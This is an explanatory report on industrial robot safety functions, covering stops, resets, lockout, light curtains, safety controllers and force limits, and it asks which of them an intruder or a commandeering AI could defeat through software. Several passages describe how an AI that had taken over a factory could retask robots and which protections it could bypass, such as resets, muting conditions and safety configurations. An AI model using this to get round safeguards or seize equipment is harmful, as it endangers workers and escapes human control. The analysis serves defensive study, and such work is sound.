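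*Safety-rated Stop Function*, from the Korean collaborative robot maker Doosan Robotics, gives failure rates for one of the company's robots. The emergency stop, triggered by the button on the pendant or by one connected to the controller's terminals, has a dangerous failure rate of 2.87 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is PL e. The protective stop, used with light curtains and safety mats, has a rate of 1.78 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or PL d. Among 1,000 robots running all year, that means one dangerous failure of the emergency stop every four years and about one and a half of the protective stop each year. The emergency stop can be set to act as safe torque off or safe stop 1, which is the default. The protective stop can also act as safe stop 2, which leaves the motors powered. Because both stops can be configured this way, both rely on safety-rated software.

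Safe torque off saves the maker the cost of the contactors and lets the machine restart faster, because the drive stays connected to its supply. This also means the drive cabinet still holds voltage that is dangerous to maintenance workers, even though the motor has no torque.

Some engineers still prefer relays for reasons unrelated to security. *Safety Relay or Safety PLC?*, published by DigiKey, which sells both, argues that a dedicated relay's simplicity reduces mistakes during installation and throughout the machine's life. It suggests a hybrid in which an ordinary PLC runs the machine and a separate relay handles safety. This would also help in a commandeered factory, because an intruder who controlled the PLC would have no program to change in the relay.

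### The NIOSH comparison

The mining industry adopted programmable shutdown systems early and had trouble with them. In 1995, after mishaps with programmable longwall equipment, the US Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) asked researchers at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) for a new approach. One recorded mishap involved an emergency stop that did not always work. In follow-up work for NIOSH, *Programmable Electronic and Hardwired Emergency Shutdown Systems* (Sammarco, 2007) compared a PLC-based shutdown system with a hardwired one.

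The study was analytical, so no machine had to fail for it. For each design Sammarco calculated the average probability of failure on demand, the measure for functions that seldom have to act, and used that to find the SIL. The method is worth following, because it shows which parts of a stop matter most. Suppose a part fails dangerously at a constant rate λ, and nobody learns of the failure until the next test, with tests a time T apart. The failure falls on average halfway through the interval, so the part's average probability of being out of action is roughly

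λ × T / 2.

A shutdown chain needs its switch, its logic and its contactors all to work. As long as the probabilities are small, they add:

P(chain) ≈ P(switch) + P(logic) + P(contactors).

Replacing a relay with a PLC changes only the middle term of the sum, and the switch's term may be the largest. *Improve Conveyor Safety with Emergency Stop Switches*, a page from the conveyor equipment maker Martin Engineering, reports that an MSHA study of 1,100 conveyor systems in 1995 found a 2 percent failure rate for the emergency-stop switches. If that rate is read as a probability of failure on demand, the switch alone puts the chain in the SIL 1 band, which runs from 0.01 to 0.1. If the relay and contactors added 0.003, an invented figure, the total would be 0.023, and even a PLC that never failed could not bring it below 0.02.

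Testing helps far more. If that 2 percent reflected a test once a year, a monthly test would cut the switch's share to 0.02 / 12, or about 0.0017. Switches on a clean robot cell should fail less often than mine switches, which get wet, dirty and knocked about, but the same calculation applies. For ordinary faults, testing the button probably matters more than whether the logic is hardwired or runs in software.

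The formula, like the failure rates in the standards, does not account for attacks. Pressing the button every month would catch a hostile change to the PLC's program only if the altered program also malfunctioned during the test.

### Resets and restarts

Restarting a stopped machine takes several separate actions. In the Omron circuit, someone first releases the latched button, usually by twisting it, but this alone does not restore power. Someone then presses a reset button, the relay checks the contactors and closes its outputs, and the motor can have power again. The machine should still wait for a start command.

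The last step involves the ordinary program, and programmers sometimes get it wrong. In a 2025 Control Design article, Jeremy Pollard describes being called in to look at an underground drilling machine whose hydraulic motor came on by itself after an emergency stop. The hose flexed and struck the operator, who was not supposed to be there while the pump was on. The contractor had used a latched output, which keeps its value through a stop, so the run command was still on when the power returned. In the notation used earlier, the reset made S true while R had never gone false.

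An intruder with access to the ordinary controls could deliberately cause the same effect. Resetting the welding cell allows motion under whatever program is then in the PLC and the robot controller. Owners who stop a commandeered cell would therefore want to keep the emergency stop pressed until they had dealt with the software.

Software can't release a latched emergency stop button, which has to be released by hand, but in some designs the separate reset doesn't need a physical button. A relay may allow automatic reset, which engineers use for some gates that nobody can walk through. An integrator can also connect a PLC output to the reset input, so that the PLC triggers the reset instead of a person. Designs that use a safety program may accept a reset from an operator screen. In all three cases the emergency stop stays in effect while the button is pressed in, but once the button is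 released, the last barrier to a restart can be ordinary software.

Protective stops are easier to reset than emergency stops. On Doosan Robotics' arms, with the function enabled and the tool inside its collaborative zone, a worker can resume the job after a protective stop by pushing the arm, which still requires someone to be at the robot. Some collaborative robots also accept a network command to clear a protective stop. This helps integrators who want to control the whole line from one screen, but an intruder could also use it, though a robot that still detects a person should stop again at once.

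### Keys, grips and slow speed

A programmer who has to stand inside the welding cell while the robots are powered depends on three further protections: the mode selector, the enabling switch and the speed limit.

The mode selector determines which safety functions apply. An open gate stops the robots in automatic mode but not in manual. On older cells the selector is a key, and the programmer takes the key inside so that nobody can switch the cell back to automatic. Many current controllers use an access code instead, as the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 permits. Some can also take the mode from an input signal or a remote command, so software can change the mode without anyone operating the selector.

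Changing a robot's operating mode would give an intruder limited power on its own. Switching an empty cell to manual slows the robots and prevents them from moving unless someone holds the enabling switch. Switching to automatic while a programmer is inside would be dangerous, but the open gate should trigger a safety function that keeps the robots still. The programmer is in danger if the intruder controls both the mode selector and the gate function, and in many modern cells the same safety controller handles both. Safety controllers often have a key switch that determines whether anyone can load a new program. When attackers reached the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017, the switch was set to allow this.

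The enabling switch has three positions because a frightened person may either let go or clench. The middle position permits motion, while releasing the switch or squeezing it hard stops the robot. After a hard squeeze, the programmer has to release the switch fully before the middle position works again, so loosening the grip cannot restart the robot. No mainstream maker appears to offer a command that replaces holding the switch. However, the switch's signal passes through safety-rated software in most new controllers, and on some collaborative robots the switch has been an optional extra, so robots installed without one lack this protection.

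The reduced-speed limit of 250 millimetres per second gives the programmer time to react and doesn't depend on them holding a control. If they take half a second to react, the arm moves 12.5 centimetres at that speed, compared with a metre at 2 metres per second. On newer robots a safety function monitors the limit, but on older ones only ordinary software may enforce it. Some robots also have a faster manual mode for checking a finished program, which the operator has to select deliberately.

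Manual mode matters indirectly to retasking. Programmers traditionally teach a robot its positions from inside the cell, with a pendant in one hand and their fingers on the enabling switch. An AI that loaded its programs over the network would skip this, but no programmer would be there on the first slow pass to notice, for example, that a gripper was two centimetres from a clamp.

### A padlock on the main switch

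None of the protections described so far is enough when a repair puts a worker's body among the machine's moving parts. US workplace rules call for lockout, in which the worker turns off the main disconnect, a switch that physically separates the machine from its electrical supply, and padlocks the handle. Each person working on the machine adds a lock and keeps the key. They then release or block any remaining energy, such as compressed air, the weight of a raised robot arm or charge in the drives, and try to start the machine to confirm that it has no power.

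Under OSHA's rule, push buttons, selector switches and other control-circuit devices do not count as isolating devices. That excludes emergency stops, interlocked gates and safe torque off, however high their performance level, because each acts on a circuit that signals something else to cut the power. The rule makes an exception for minor servicing that is routine and part of production, which can rely on other effective protection, so a worker clearing a jammed panel will often depend on the gate interlock. Another exception is that a machine that runs from a wall socket needs no padlock if the person working on it has pulled the plug and keeps it under their own control, which would usually be true of the bench robot.

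Lockout is the protection in the cell that software is least able to undo. Some large breakers have motors that let a control system open and close them remotely, and an intruder might command one to close, but a padlock through the handle blocks the mechanism itself. Lockout also removes power from parts of the cell that an emergency stop leaves running. Its weakness for owners trying to retake a commandeered factory is that it requires a person at each switch who knows which cell that switch feeds.

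A wall switch cannot cut power to a robot that runs on its own battery. If the robot also stands on two legs, turning it off can make it fall, which is not a risk with a bolted-down arm.

### Stopping a robot that has to balance

A humanoid stays upright by continually correcting its balance through its ankles, knees and hips. If it loses power, it falls within a second or two. If it weighs 60 kilograms and its centre of mass drops from 0.9 metres to 0.1, the fall releases 60 × 9.8 × 0.8, or about 470 joules, as much as a 10-kilogram sack dropped from nearly five metres. Brakes on the joints would not prevent this, because a rigid robot on two small feet topples too. A person within reach of the robot's arms may also be close enough for it to land on.

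The gentler alternative resembles a category 1 stop stretched to several seconds, in which the robot squats or sits and then loses power. The sensors, balance software and joint drives must all work throughout. If the person pressed the button because the balance software was misbehaving, the stop depends on that same faulty software. A timer can limit the duration by cutting torque after a set period, but a robot still standing at that point will fall.

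The best way to stop a robot depends largely on the purpose of the stop. A worker beside the robot needs it not to hit or fall on anyone. Owners whose robots had come under someone else's control would mainly want them to stop working, even if a humanoid fell to the floor when it lost power. For that purpose, cutting power immediately is the better design because it doesn't depend on the software, provided that people can get clear first.

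No published international standard yet fully covers robots that balance actively in factories. According to the proposal for a new standard, ISO 25785-1, such robots were already in use at facilities, but the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes them, ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482, for service robots, does not cover industrial sites. Serbia's standards institute lists the draft as having reached the end of a working-draft stage on 21 June 2025. A parallel European project began on 9 January 2026, according to DIN, the German standards body.

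ISO's catalogue lists the document as a committee draft under consultation, with the enquiry and approval stages still to come. It covers robots that "could become unstable in the absence of power", whether they have legs or balance on wheels. It excludes robots whose speed and direction only an operator controls, so it would not cover a humanoid that someone drives remotely from start to finish. Part 2 is to cover integrating these robots into workplaces.

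In the meantime each maker decides how its robots stop. The heise online article *Figure AI establishes center for the safety of humanoid robots* is too sweeping when it says that humanoids have no shutdown device like an emergency-stop button, since a court case against Figure AI is partly about what happened to a certified one.

Figure AI is a Californian company that builds humanoid robots for factories and eventually for homes. Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, sued it in the federal court for northern California on 21 November 2025, alleging that it had fired him days after he raised safety concerns (Bloomberg Law, *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks*, 2025). According to Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots*, the complaint describes a robot that malfunctioned and punched a refrigerator,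 leaving a quarter-inch-deep gash in its steel door and narrowly missing an employee. In this account, Gruendel then pushed for an emergency-stop button to protect people working near the robots, and the company at first seemed to cooperate but later more or less abandoned the effort.

Other summaries of the complaint differ. *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), by the French law firm DDG, says that he recommended keeping a certified emergency stop and objected when the company discontinued work on safety certification. *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (2025), a post by the technology blogger Mike Kalil, lists an emergency-stop certification among the safety features that Figure allegedly removed or downgraded, and says that employees stood near the robots without reliable emergency-stop controls. The accounts may describe one episode or several. A robot whose emergency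 stop lost its certification could still have a working button, which would be a lesser failing than having no button.

Figure denies the allegations. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his claims were "falsehoods that Figure will thoroughly discredit in court", a statement that Gizmodo and Mike Kalil also quote. Gruendel says he received a raise and a favourable review in the weeks before he lost his job. However a court rules on the dismissal, certification alone would not have shown that pressing the button left a balancing robot in a safe state, because someone would first have had to decide whether the robot should sit down or fall.

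## Guards, light curtains and safety controllers

An emergency stop depends on someone noticing trouble and reaching a button. The welding cell's gate and light curtain trigger a protective stop automatically, and they must do so early enough for the robots to stop before a person reaches them. Most such devices now pass their signal through software at some point, though manufacturers protect that software more closely than the welding program.

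### Gates, beams and scanners

The switch on an interlocked gate detects that the gate has moved, not that a person has entered, and the designer assumes that whoever opened it is about to walk in. In the traditional type, a metal tongue on the gate fits into a switch on the frame, and pulling the tongue out forces two pairs of contacts apart, much as pressing an emergency stop button does. If the contacts feed only a safety relay and contactors, the circuit contains no software.

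Many newer gates carry a small coded transponder instead, like the chip in a door pass. A reader on the frame keeps its two outputs on only while it recognises that transponder. Designers choose this type where workers might defeat a simpler switch with a spare tongue. The reader has a processor that runs safety-rated software, but an intruder on the plant network usually has no connection to the reader.

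Some robots take longer to stop than a person takes to open the gate and reach in. For these, the designer can move the fence outwards or fit guard locking, a bolt that holds the gate shut until the robots have stopped. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the current edition of ISO 13855, adds requirements for where to put gates with and without guard locking.

Guard locking also gives ordinary software a way to keep staff out. In a common arrangement, the PLC sends an unlock request and the safety controller allows the gate to unlock once the robots have stopped. An intruder who controlled the PLC could withhold the request, keeping the gate locked to maintenance staff while the robots ran, even though every safety function still worked. Staff could press the emergency stop, and most of these locks also have a mechanical release.

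A light curtain has two columns, one on each side of an opening. The first sends infrared pulses from a row of small lamps, one after another, and the second checks for each pulse at a set time. If a pulse fails to arrive, the curtain switches off two outputs, usually within a few hundredths of a second. At intervals, the curtain also interrupts each output to check that it can still switch off, but only for a fraction of a millisecond, which is too brief to stop anything. A processor manages the timing and the tests, so a light curtain depends on safety-rated software even when it feeds a plain relay.

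The distance between the beams determines how large an object the curtain can miss. If the beams are 10 millimetres wide and 40 millimetres apart, centre to centre, a rod 45 millimetres thick could partly cover two beams without fully covering either. A rod 50 millimetres thick always covers at least one beam completely, so the curtain has a detection capability of 50 millimetres.

A safety laser scanner monitors an area instead of a line. It sends laser pulses off a rotating mirror and times the echoes. A pulse takes about 33 nanoseconds to reach a leg 5 metres away and return. The scanner compares each measured distance with a protective field, a shape that the integrator draws on a computer and loads into the device. Anything inside the field triggers a protective stop. A larger warning field around it can slow the robot first, and signals from the cell can switch the scanner between stored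 fields as the robot moves to another part of its work.

The boundary a scanner guards is therefore a setting. ABB's *Functional safety and SafeMove* (2025), the manual for the safety options in the company's current robot controllers, describes a tool that calculates the scanner's zones from the robot's speed, its payload and a realistic speed for an approaching person. The tool also writes matching logic into the robot's safety configuration. If someone later changes only the field or only the robot's speed limit, the two no longer match. A scanner is safety-rated, like a light curtain, but it has more settings that an intruder could change.

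### Working out the distance

ISO 13855 answers the question of how far a curtain must stand from the danger. The 2010 edition used

S = K × T + C,

where S is the separation distance, K the speed of the approaching person, T the time from detection to standstill, and C the distance a person can reach past the curtain before it detects them. The 2024 edition splits the last term in two. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the new form as

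S = (K × T) + D + Z.

D (D_DS in the standard) is the reaching distance. Z is the sum of supplements for factors such as measurement errors, reflections and brakes that lose torque. K is 2,000 millimetres per second for a moving hand and 1,600 for a walking person. Designers first calculate the distance with 2,000. If the result exceeds 500 millimetres, they may recalculate with 1,600, but the distance must not be less than 500 millimetres.

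In this example, the curtain with 40 millimetres between beams is across the loading opening of the welding cell. The time T is the sum of the reaction time of the curtain and safety controller, the stopping time of the robots, and a tolerance added by the designer. If these are 0.05, 0.40 and 0.05 seconds, T is 0.5 seconds. A designer who measures T instead of calculating it has to use the highest of ten measurements.

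The reaching distance for this curtain comes from DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026), a guide from the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers. For detection capabilities above 40 and up to 55 millimetres, where the curtain should notice a forearm by the elbow, it gives

D = 12 × (50 − 40) + 208 = 328 mm.

With K at 2,000 the distance would be 1,328 millimetres, well above 500, so 1,600 applies. If no supplements are needed,

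S = 1,600 × 0.5 + 328 + 0 = 1,128 mm.

The curtain has to stand at least 1.13 metres from the nearest point that the welding guns can reach, including any distance they travel while stopping. Finer beams allow a shorter distance, and so does a faster stop:

| Detection capability | Reaching distance | S if T = 0.5 s | S if T = 0.3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mm | 128 mm | 928 mm | 608 mm |
| 50 mm | 328 mm | 1,128 mm | 808 mm |
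| 70 mm | 850 mm | 1,650 mm | 1,330 mm |

The first row uses the 2010 rule for fine curtains, 8 × (d − 14), where d is the detection capability. It gives 208 millimetres at d = 40, where the newer formula starts. The value jumps in the last row because a 70-millimetre curtain may miss an arm, so the designer must allow for a whole outstretched arm. The 2010 edition had no middle band and treated a 50-millimetre curtain like the 70-millimetre one. Under the revision, the worker at this opening can be about half a metre closer.

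Scanners need more floor space. A field that lies flat above the ground detects a person's legs, but the person can lean forward and reach up to 1,200 millimetres, according to DGUV. With T at 0.5 seconds, the field would extend 2 metres beyond the danger before any supplement. For a camera system above a robot that stops in 0.3 seconds, the guide calculates a distance of 973 millimetres if the system can detect objects as small as 55 millimetres, and 1,450 millimetres if it can detect only objects of 70 millimetres or larger.

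When the machine can move towards the person, the formula adds a term for the machine's own travel. If a driverless truck carrying a robot moves at 1,000 millimetres per second, and its safety system takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.4 seconds to brake it evenly, the truck travels 300 millimetres before stopping. The new edition also assumes that the machine may speed up during the reaction time. If the truck could accelerate at 2,000 millimetres per second squared, this adds 10 millimetres, for a total of 310. This allowance also covers a hostile command from the truck's ordinary controls during the reaction time, as long as the safety system still brakes the truck.

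### What the distance leaves open

The formula sets how close people may stand to the robots while they run. It does not include the part in the clamps or the program in the robot controller, so if the welding robots built something else at the same speed and with the same load, the distance would stay 1,128 millimetres and the curtain would work as before.

A new task can still make the distance too short, because heavier tools and faster movements lengthen the stopping time. If T rose from 0.5 to 0.7 seconds, the required distance would grow to 1,448 millimetres, and the existing curtain would be 320 millimetres too close. It would trigger a stop as quickly as before, but someone walking in could reach the robots while they were still moving. No alarm would sound beforehand, because the curtain detects only whether its beams are clear.

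The calculation has limits even in a cell that nobody has tampered with. BSI's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the British edition of the standard, does not cover people who run, jump or fall. If the gap between curtain and robots is more than a metre, a worker can stand inside it undetected by the beams, so the stop has to hold until somebody presses a reset button outside. According to an interview in Controls, Drives & Automation, a trade magazine, designers must now calculate how far the button has to be from the danger zone, so that nobody can press it from within. That distance does not protect a worker inside if the cell also accepts a reset from a screen or a network message.

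### Letting material through

If car bodies enter the welding cell on a conveyor, through a second opening with its own light curtain, each body would break the beams and stop the robots. Muting prevents this by automatically suspending the curtain while a body passes. The integrator places two sensor beams so that they cross just behind the curtain. A car body interrupts both almost together and keeps them interrupted, which a person is too narrow to do. The safety controller suspends the curtain only if the sensors respond in the right order and within a set time, and it ends the suspension when the body has cleared them or a time limit expires. The opening should fit the body closely enough that nobody can walk in beside it.

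During muting, the safety system by design permits motion while the light curtain is interrupted. Anyone who could loosen the conditions for muting could therefore make the curtain ineffective without removing it. If these conditions are set in the safety controller's program, loosening them takes the same access as any other change to that program. The muting sensors are often ordinary photocells, and integrators sometimes add a signal from the ordinary PLC, such as one that the conveyor is running. That is harmless as long as the signal is only an additional condition that must be true for muting to start. An integrator who let the PLC start muting on its own would make the curtain's protection depend on ordinary software, even if the curtain is certified.

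### Inside a safety controller

A safety controller reads its inputs, runs the safety program and sets its outputs, typically many times a second. An ordinary PLC does the same, but a safety controller does the computation at least twice in each cycle. Usually, two processors work through the same inputs separately and compare results. Some products instead run the program twice on one processor, the second time in a different encoded form, so that a damaged circuit is unlikely to produce the same wrong answer both times.

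FANUC, a Japanese robot maker, builds this arrangement into its robot controllers. Its *Dual Check Safety Function Operator's Manual* (2012) describes two independent processors that check each other's data, each able to shut down motor power through its own channel. If their results differ, the outputs switch off, which cuts the robots' power and stops them. The controller also tests its own hardware and software at intervals so that small faults do not accumulate unseen. Under the manual, owners should still try the emergency stop or restart the controller at least twice a year. Texas Instruments makes chips for such controllers, and its *ISO 13849 in factory automation* (2022) puts most industrial machinery in category 3 or 4 of ISO 13849 and at PL d, occasionally PL e.

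Safety programs and settings also carry a "signature", which is often only a checksum and doesn't prove who approved them. FANUC's signature number is a 32-bit checksum of the safety settings. If a memory fault changed the settings at random, the chance of the number staying the same would be about one in 4.3 billion. The number is therefore excellent for detecting accidental changes, and also for detecting tampering if somebody compares it with a number recorded earlier and stored elsewhere. FANUC's controller can also keep an output on while the number matches the last one a user confirmed, and switch it off when the two differ, but the manual warns that this output is not a safety function.

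Loading a new safety program normally requires a password or login, and the key switch, if the controller has one, must be set to allow the change. ABB's *Checklist for configuration and wiring* for the AC500-S, a safety controller for machines in general, also calls for the owner to set up procedures, such as limiting access to the cabinet, that prevent accidental changes to the controller's internal software. A locked cabinet keeps someone from plugging a laptop into the controller, but it doesn't block changes sent over the network, if the controller accepts them.

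### One device for both kinds of control

Safety controllers were originally separate devices, and many are still sold that way. Manufacturers now also sell systems that combine ordinary and safety control. ABB's AC500-S family runs the ordinary and safety programs on separate processor modules, and *Programming of AC500-S safety CPU* instructs engineers to load the ordinary project first and then the safety project. Rockwell's GuardLogix controllers integrate the two more closely, as one product programmed in one environment.

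A combined controller runs the safety program and the ordinary program in one device, so an internal boundary between them replaces the physical separation of two controllers. The safety program can read ordinary values, and the ordinary program can read safety values but cannot write them. Hauke and colleagues set this rule for a shared programming system, and the maker's software enforces it. An intruder who had altered the ordinary program would still have to get past that boundary. But the two programs share a network connection, and often an engineering computer whose user may hold the passwords for both.

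Rockwell Automation's security notice *Logix 5370 and 5570 Controllers Vulnerable To Denial of Service Via CIP* (June 2026) describes a flaw that the company found in its own testing. A malformed network message could put a controller into a fault that cleared only when someone reloaded its program. The flaw affected GuardLogix safety models as well as ordinary ones. Rockwell fixed it in new firmware and listed no known exploitation. A safety controller in that state should leave its outputs off, so an intruder could use the flaw to stop machines but not to keep them running with a gate open. To restart, owners would need a copy of the program that they could trust.

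### Safety messages on an ordinary network

Running a pair of wires from every gate and curtain to the safety controller is expensive in a large plant, so many cells send safety signals over the same cables as production data. Engineers call such a cable a black channel, meaning that the safety calculation does not rely on it to deliver messages correctly. The equipment at each end has to detect when a message is lost, repeated, delayed, damaged or delivered to the wrong device.

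Safety protocols such as PROFIsafe and CIP Safety detect communication errors by adding information to each message. A running number exposes a lost or repeated message, an address pair exposes a misdelivered one, and a checksum exposes damage. The receiver goes to its safe state if no valid message arrives before its timer runs out. Two gates with the same address could be confused, so for the AC500-S, ABB has engineers verify that no two address settings are ambiguous and calls for a manual check of the values for each safety device.

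Sending messages over a network adds a slight delay, which FANUC puts at up to 4 milliseconds for its PROFINET version. A walking person covers 6.4 millimetres in 4 milliseconds. The designer adds the delay to T. Using a network need not lower the safety rating, and FANUC claims PL e for several of its network functions, one level above the rating of its position and speed limits.

All of these measures address accidents. A checksum exposes random damage because random changes seldom match it, but the method is public, so someone who writes a false message can calculate the right checksum for it. Proving who sent a message requires a secret key, which some industrial network standards offer as a separate security layer and older equipment usually lacks. An intruder who only disturbed the traffic would make the timers run out and stop the robots. Forging valid messages would mean attacking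 safety-rated software from outside the controller, and whether that works depends on the protocol, the network and its monitoring.

### Limits programmed into the robot

The gate, curtain and scanner protect people by detecting a person or an open entrance. Robot controllers can also enforce certified limits on the arm's own movement, whether or not anyone is nearby. FANUC's version is Dual Check Safety, and ABB's is SafeMove. Both use the sensors already in the joints to compare the arm's movement with the configured limits, and remove motor power or brake the robot when it exceeds one.

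ABB's SafeMove can supervise the position, speed and orientation of the tool, the position and speed of each axis, and, on some robots, the force at the tool, which matters mainly for collaborative robots. A customer with the right option can define up to 16 zones. An orientation limit can keep a laser or water jet from pointing at the operator's window. FANUC offers similar limits. On both ABB and FANUC robots, input signals can switch the supervision of a zone on and off, so that a robot may, for example, enter the loading area only when a mat detects nobody standing there. Epson's *Robot Controller Safety Function Manual* also describes limits on speed and position.

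A limit triggers after the arm has crossed it. FANUC's controller checks every 8 milliseconds by default, so an arm moving at 2 metres per second may travel 16 millimetres past the limit before the controller detects it, and the arm then needs its full stopping distance. Integrators either draw the zone well inside the fence or turn on a function that predicts where the arm would stop and triggers earlier.

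These functions can replace mechanical stops. ABB, for example, offers supervised axis ranges as an alternative, which saves bolting and unbolting stops and lets a robot's working range change with production needs. Replacing the stops also moves the protection from the class with no software in the path to the safety-rated class, and a floor plan of the cell would not show the change.

The safety functions leave several gaps in the welding cell. Neither maker's functions supervise the axis that closes a servo-driven welding gun, so the safety limits would not stop the jaws from closing. FANUC's software checks the tool's shape only if the integrator has entered a model of it, and it checks that model rather than the tool actually fitted. If someone fitted a longer gripper for new work without updating the model, the gripper's tip could reach beyond the zone while the controller still used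 the old gun's dimensions. Both companies sell the functions as options, so a factory's robots may not have them.

A robot with zone and speed limits can weld a different product inside the same zone at the same speed without exceeding them. ABB says that users normally configure SafeMove once and then never change it "until the robot is used for a different purpose". An intruder would need to change the limits only if the new purpose required exceeding them, for instance if a welding robot had to hand parts over the fence to the next cell.

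### What it takes to change a limit

The makers' official procedures differ in how far they require a person at the robot.

FANUC keeps the position and speed limits in a separate, checked area of memory. Users edit a working copy, and an "apply" operation copies it across. The menus stay protected unless the enable switch on the teach pendant is on. Applying the change requires a code number, which FANUC urges owners to change from the factory setting, although owners can let selected users skip the code and rely on their password. The new values take effect only after the user checks them on the screen and switches the controller off and on. Someone restoring an old backup can alter the working copy without the code, but the controller then raises an alarm and the robot won't run until somebody applies the settings. FANUC notes that this alarm is not a safety function. Changing the limits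 on these robots through the official procedure therefore requires a person with a pendant, though an optional function lets one pendant operate several robots, so that person may be at a different robot.

The main barrier in ABB's system is the login. Anyone may draw up a configuration, but only a user with a particular right may load it, from the pendant or from a computer running ABB's programming software, and the restart afterwards can be remote. The owner is then supposed to test every changed limit by driving the robot into it, sign a printed report with the checksum, and mark the configuration as validated and locked. The controller does not enforce all of this. According to ABB's *Product manual* (2023) for one of its smaller robots, running in automatic mode with the configuration unlocked produces a warning message. ABB's *Configuration of two SafetyIO-base laser scanners (RobotWare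 7.6 or later)* (2023) does include a step that brings a person to the machine. Someone moves the robot to a reference position, which under manual control requires holding the enabling switch, and synchronises it from the pendant.

Universal Robots, the best-known maker of collaborative arms, protects its safety settings with a password. The pendant screen shows a checksum of the settings, and the user must confirm any changed configuration there. KUKA restricts the equivalent settings on its robots to certain user groups and uses a checksum to identify the active version.

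These are the rules for legitimate users, and the controller can't distinguish them from an intruder with a stolen password. ABB's SafeMove compares the position that the robot's main computer ordered with the position that the motors report, and stops the robot if they disagree. This catches a failing drive, but the reported position reaches the safety controller through the same main computer. The certificate covers the faults that ISO 13849 considers. It doesn't show whether the comparison would expose someone who controlled that computer, which only a security test could settle.

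### Interlocks in ordinary code

The word "interlock" also covers many rules in the ordinary PLC program, such as the welding cell's rule about the clamps. Others keep two robots from entering the same space at once, hold the conveyor until a gun has withdrawn, or refuse a program number that doesn't match the car body. The robot controller also has ordinary axis limits, which look like the safety-rated ones on screen but have no second processor checking them. None of these rules or limits has a performance level. Anyone who can edit the program can delete a rule without a separate password, signature or validation, unless the plant has added such a requirement.

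The same device can appear in more than one row below, depending on what it is wired to:

| Protection | Class | What an intruder would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Gate switch with contacts, wired to relays and contactors | No software in the path | The wiring, on site |
| Steel stop on a robot axis | No software in the path | The block, on site |
| Coded gate switch, light curtain or scanner, wired to relays | Safety-rated software | The device's own program or settings |
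| Any of these sensors, connected to a safety controller | Safety-rated software | The safety program, its settings or the safety messages |
| Muting in the safety program | Safety-rated software | The conditions for muting |
| Zone, speed and orientation limits in the robot | Safety-rated software | The safety configuration |
| Gate switch wired only to an ordinary PLC | Ordinary software only | A line of the PLC program |
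| Clamp rule, collision rule, ordinary axis limits | Ordinary software only | A line of the PLC or robot program |

Many of the rules in the last row protect equipment. A welding gun that closes on an open clamp can bend both, and two robots that collide may need weeks of repairs. An AI that had taken over the cell and needed working robots would have reason to keep such rules, or to replace them with ones suited to its new task.

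## Force limits on collaborative robots

Designers limit how hard a collaborative robot can touch a worker when it works without a fence, an approach called power and force limiting. This protection depends partly on the arm's physical design and partly on settings in its safety software, and an intruder on the network could change only the settings.

### How an arm detects a touch

Many collaborative arms detect contact through their own motors. The controller uses a model of the arm's weight and inertia to calculate the current each motor should need for the next movement. If the elbow hits someone's shoulder, a motor draws more current than expected, and the controller treats the difference as an outside force. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes early systems that worked this way and stopped the robot at any contact. Other arms,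 such as KUKA's LBR iiwa, have a torque sensor in every joint. Builders can also cover an arm with a sensitive skin such as AIRSKIN, whose pads register a change in air pressure when pressed.

Detecting contact through the motors or joints works only if the controller has the correct weight of whatever the gripper is holding. If a part is two kilograms heavier than the controller expects, the extra 20 newtons look like a contact, and the arm may stop when it has touched nothing. Anyone who gives the robot new parts therefore has to enter the parts' weight.

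After contact, the arm stops or backs away slightly so it doesn't keep pressing on a trapped hand. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017) also calls for a way to free someone who is stuck, such as a switch that releases the arm's brakes.

To avoid unnecessary stops, Rustler, Misar and Hoffmann (2024), in *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, programmed a UR10e, a collaborative arm from Universal Robots, to estimate the force of each contact and carry on if it was below the permitted limit. This raised productivity by more than 45 percent in a mock pick-and-place task. However, the robot's own safety controller stops the arm when a motor's current exceeds a threshold or the arm leaves its path, and even at its least restrictive setting it sometimes acted before their program could. They got round the problem by laying 30 millimetres of foam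 on the object that the robot struck. This shows that commanding an arm's motion does not by itself give control over its safety functions, although the researchers were not trying to break into the safety controller.

### Where the body limits come from

To set a force limit, an integrator needs to know how much force a person can take. ISO/TS 15066, published in 2016, gave limits for 29 points on the body, grouped into 12 regions. Each region has a force limit and each point has a pressure limit, because a narrow edge can hurt at a force that would be harmless from a padded surface. The limits are lower for clamping, where the body part cannot move away, than for a brief impact, where it can recoil. The values below come from DGUV's list. Where a region contains several points, the pressure column gives the range.

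| Body region | Force when clamped (N) | Pressure when clamped (N/cm²) | Force in a free impact (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 130 | 110–130 | none given |
| Face | 65 | 110 | none given |
| Neck | 150 | 140–210 | 300 |
| Back and shoulders | 210 | 160–210 | 420 |
| Chest | 140 | 120–170 | 280 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 140 | 220 |
| Pelvis | 180 | 210 | 360 |
| Upper arms and elbows | 150 | 190–220 | 300 |
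| Lower arms and wrists | 160 | 180–190 | 320 |
| Hands and fingers | 140 | 190–300 | 280 |
| Thighs and knees | 220 | 220–250 | 440 |
| Lower legs | 130 | 210–220 | 260 |

There is no limit value for free impacts to the head because designers are supposed to keep the arm away from it. The machinery-safety firm IBF Solutions confirms that ISO 10218-2:2025 now contains its own limit values. For the back of the hand, Rustler and colleagues use the new edition's limits of 140 and 280 newtons, which are the same as before.

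The pressure limits come from an experiment at the University of Mainz, summarised in DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body*. The researchers tested 100 healthy people aged 18 to 66, 40 of them metalworkers, at 29 points on the body. A machine pressed a probe against each point with steadily rising force until the person reported pain, while a film on the probe recorded the pressure. Pain thresholds varied widely. At the pad of the index finger, the most sensitive tenth of subjects felt pain by 35 newtons, half felt it by 58, and the least sensitive tenth felt it only above 102.

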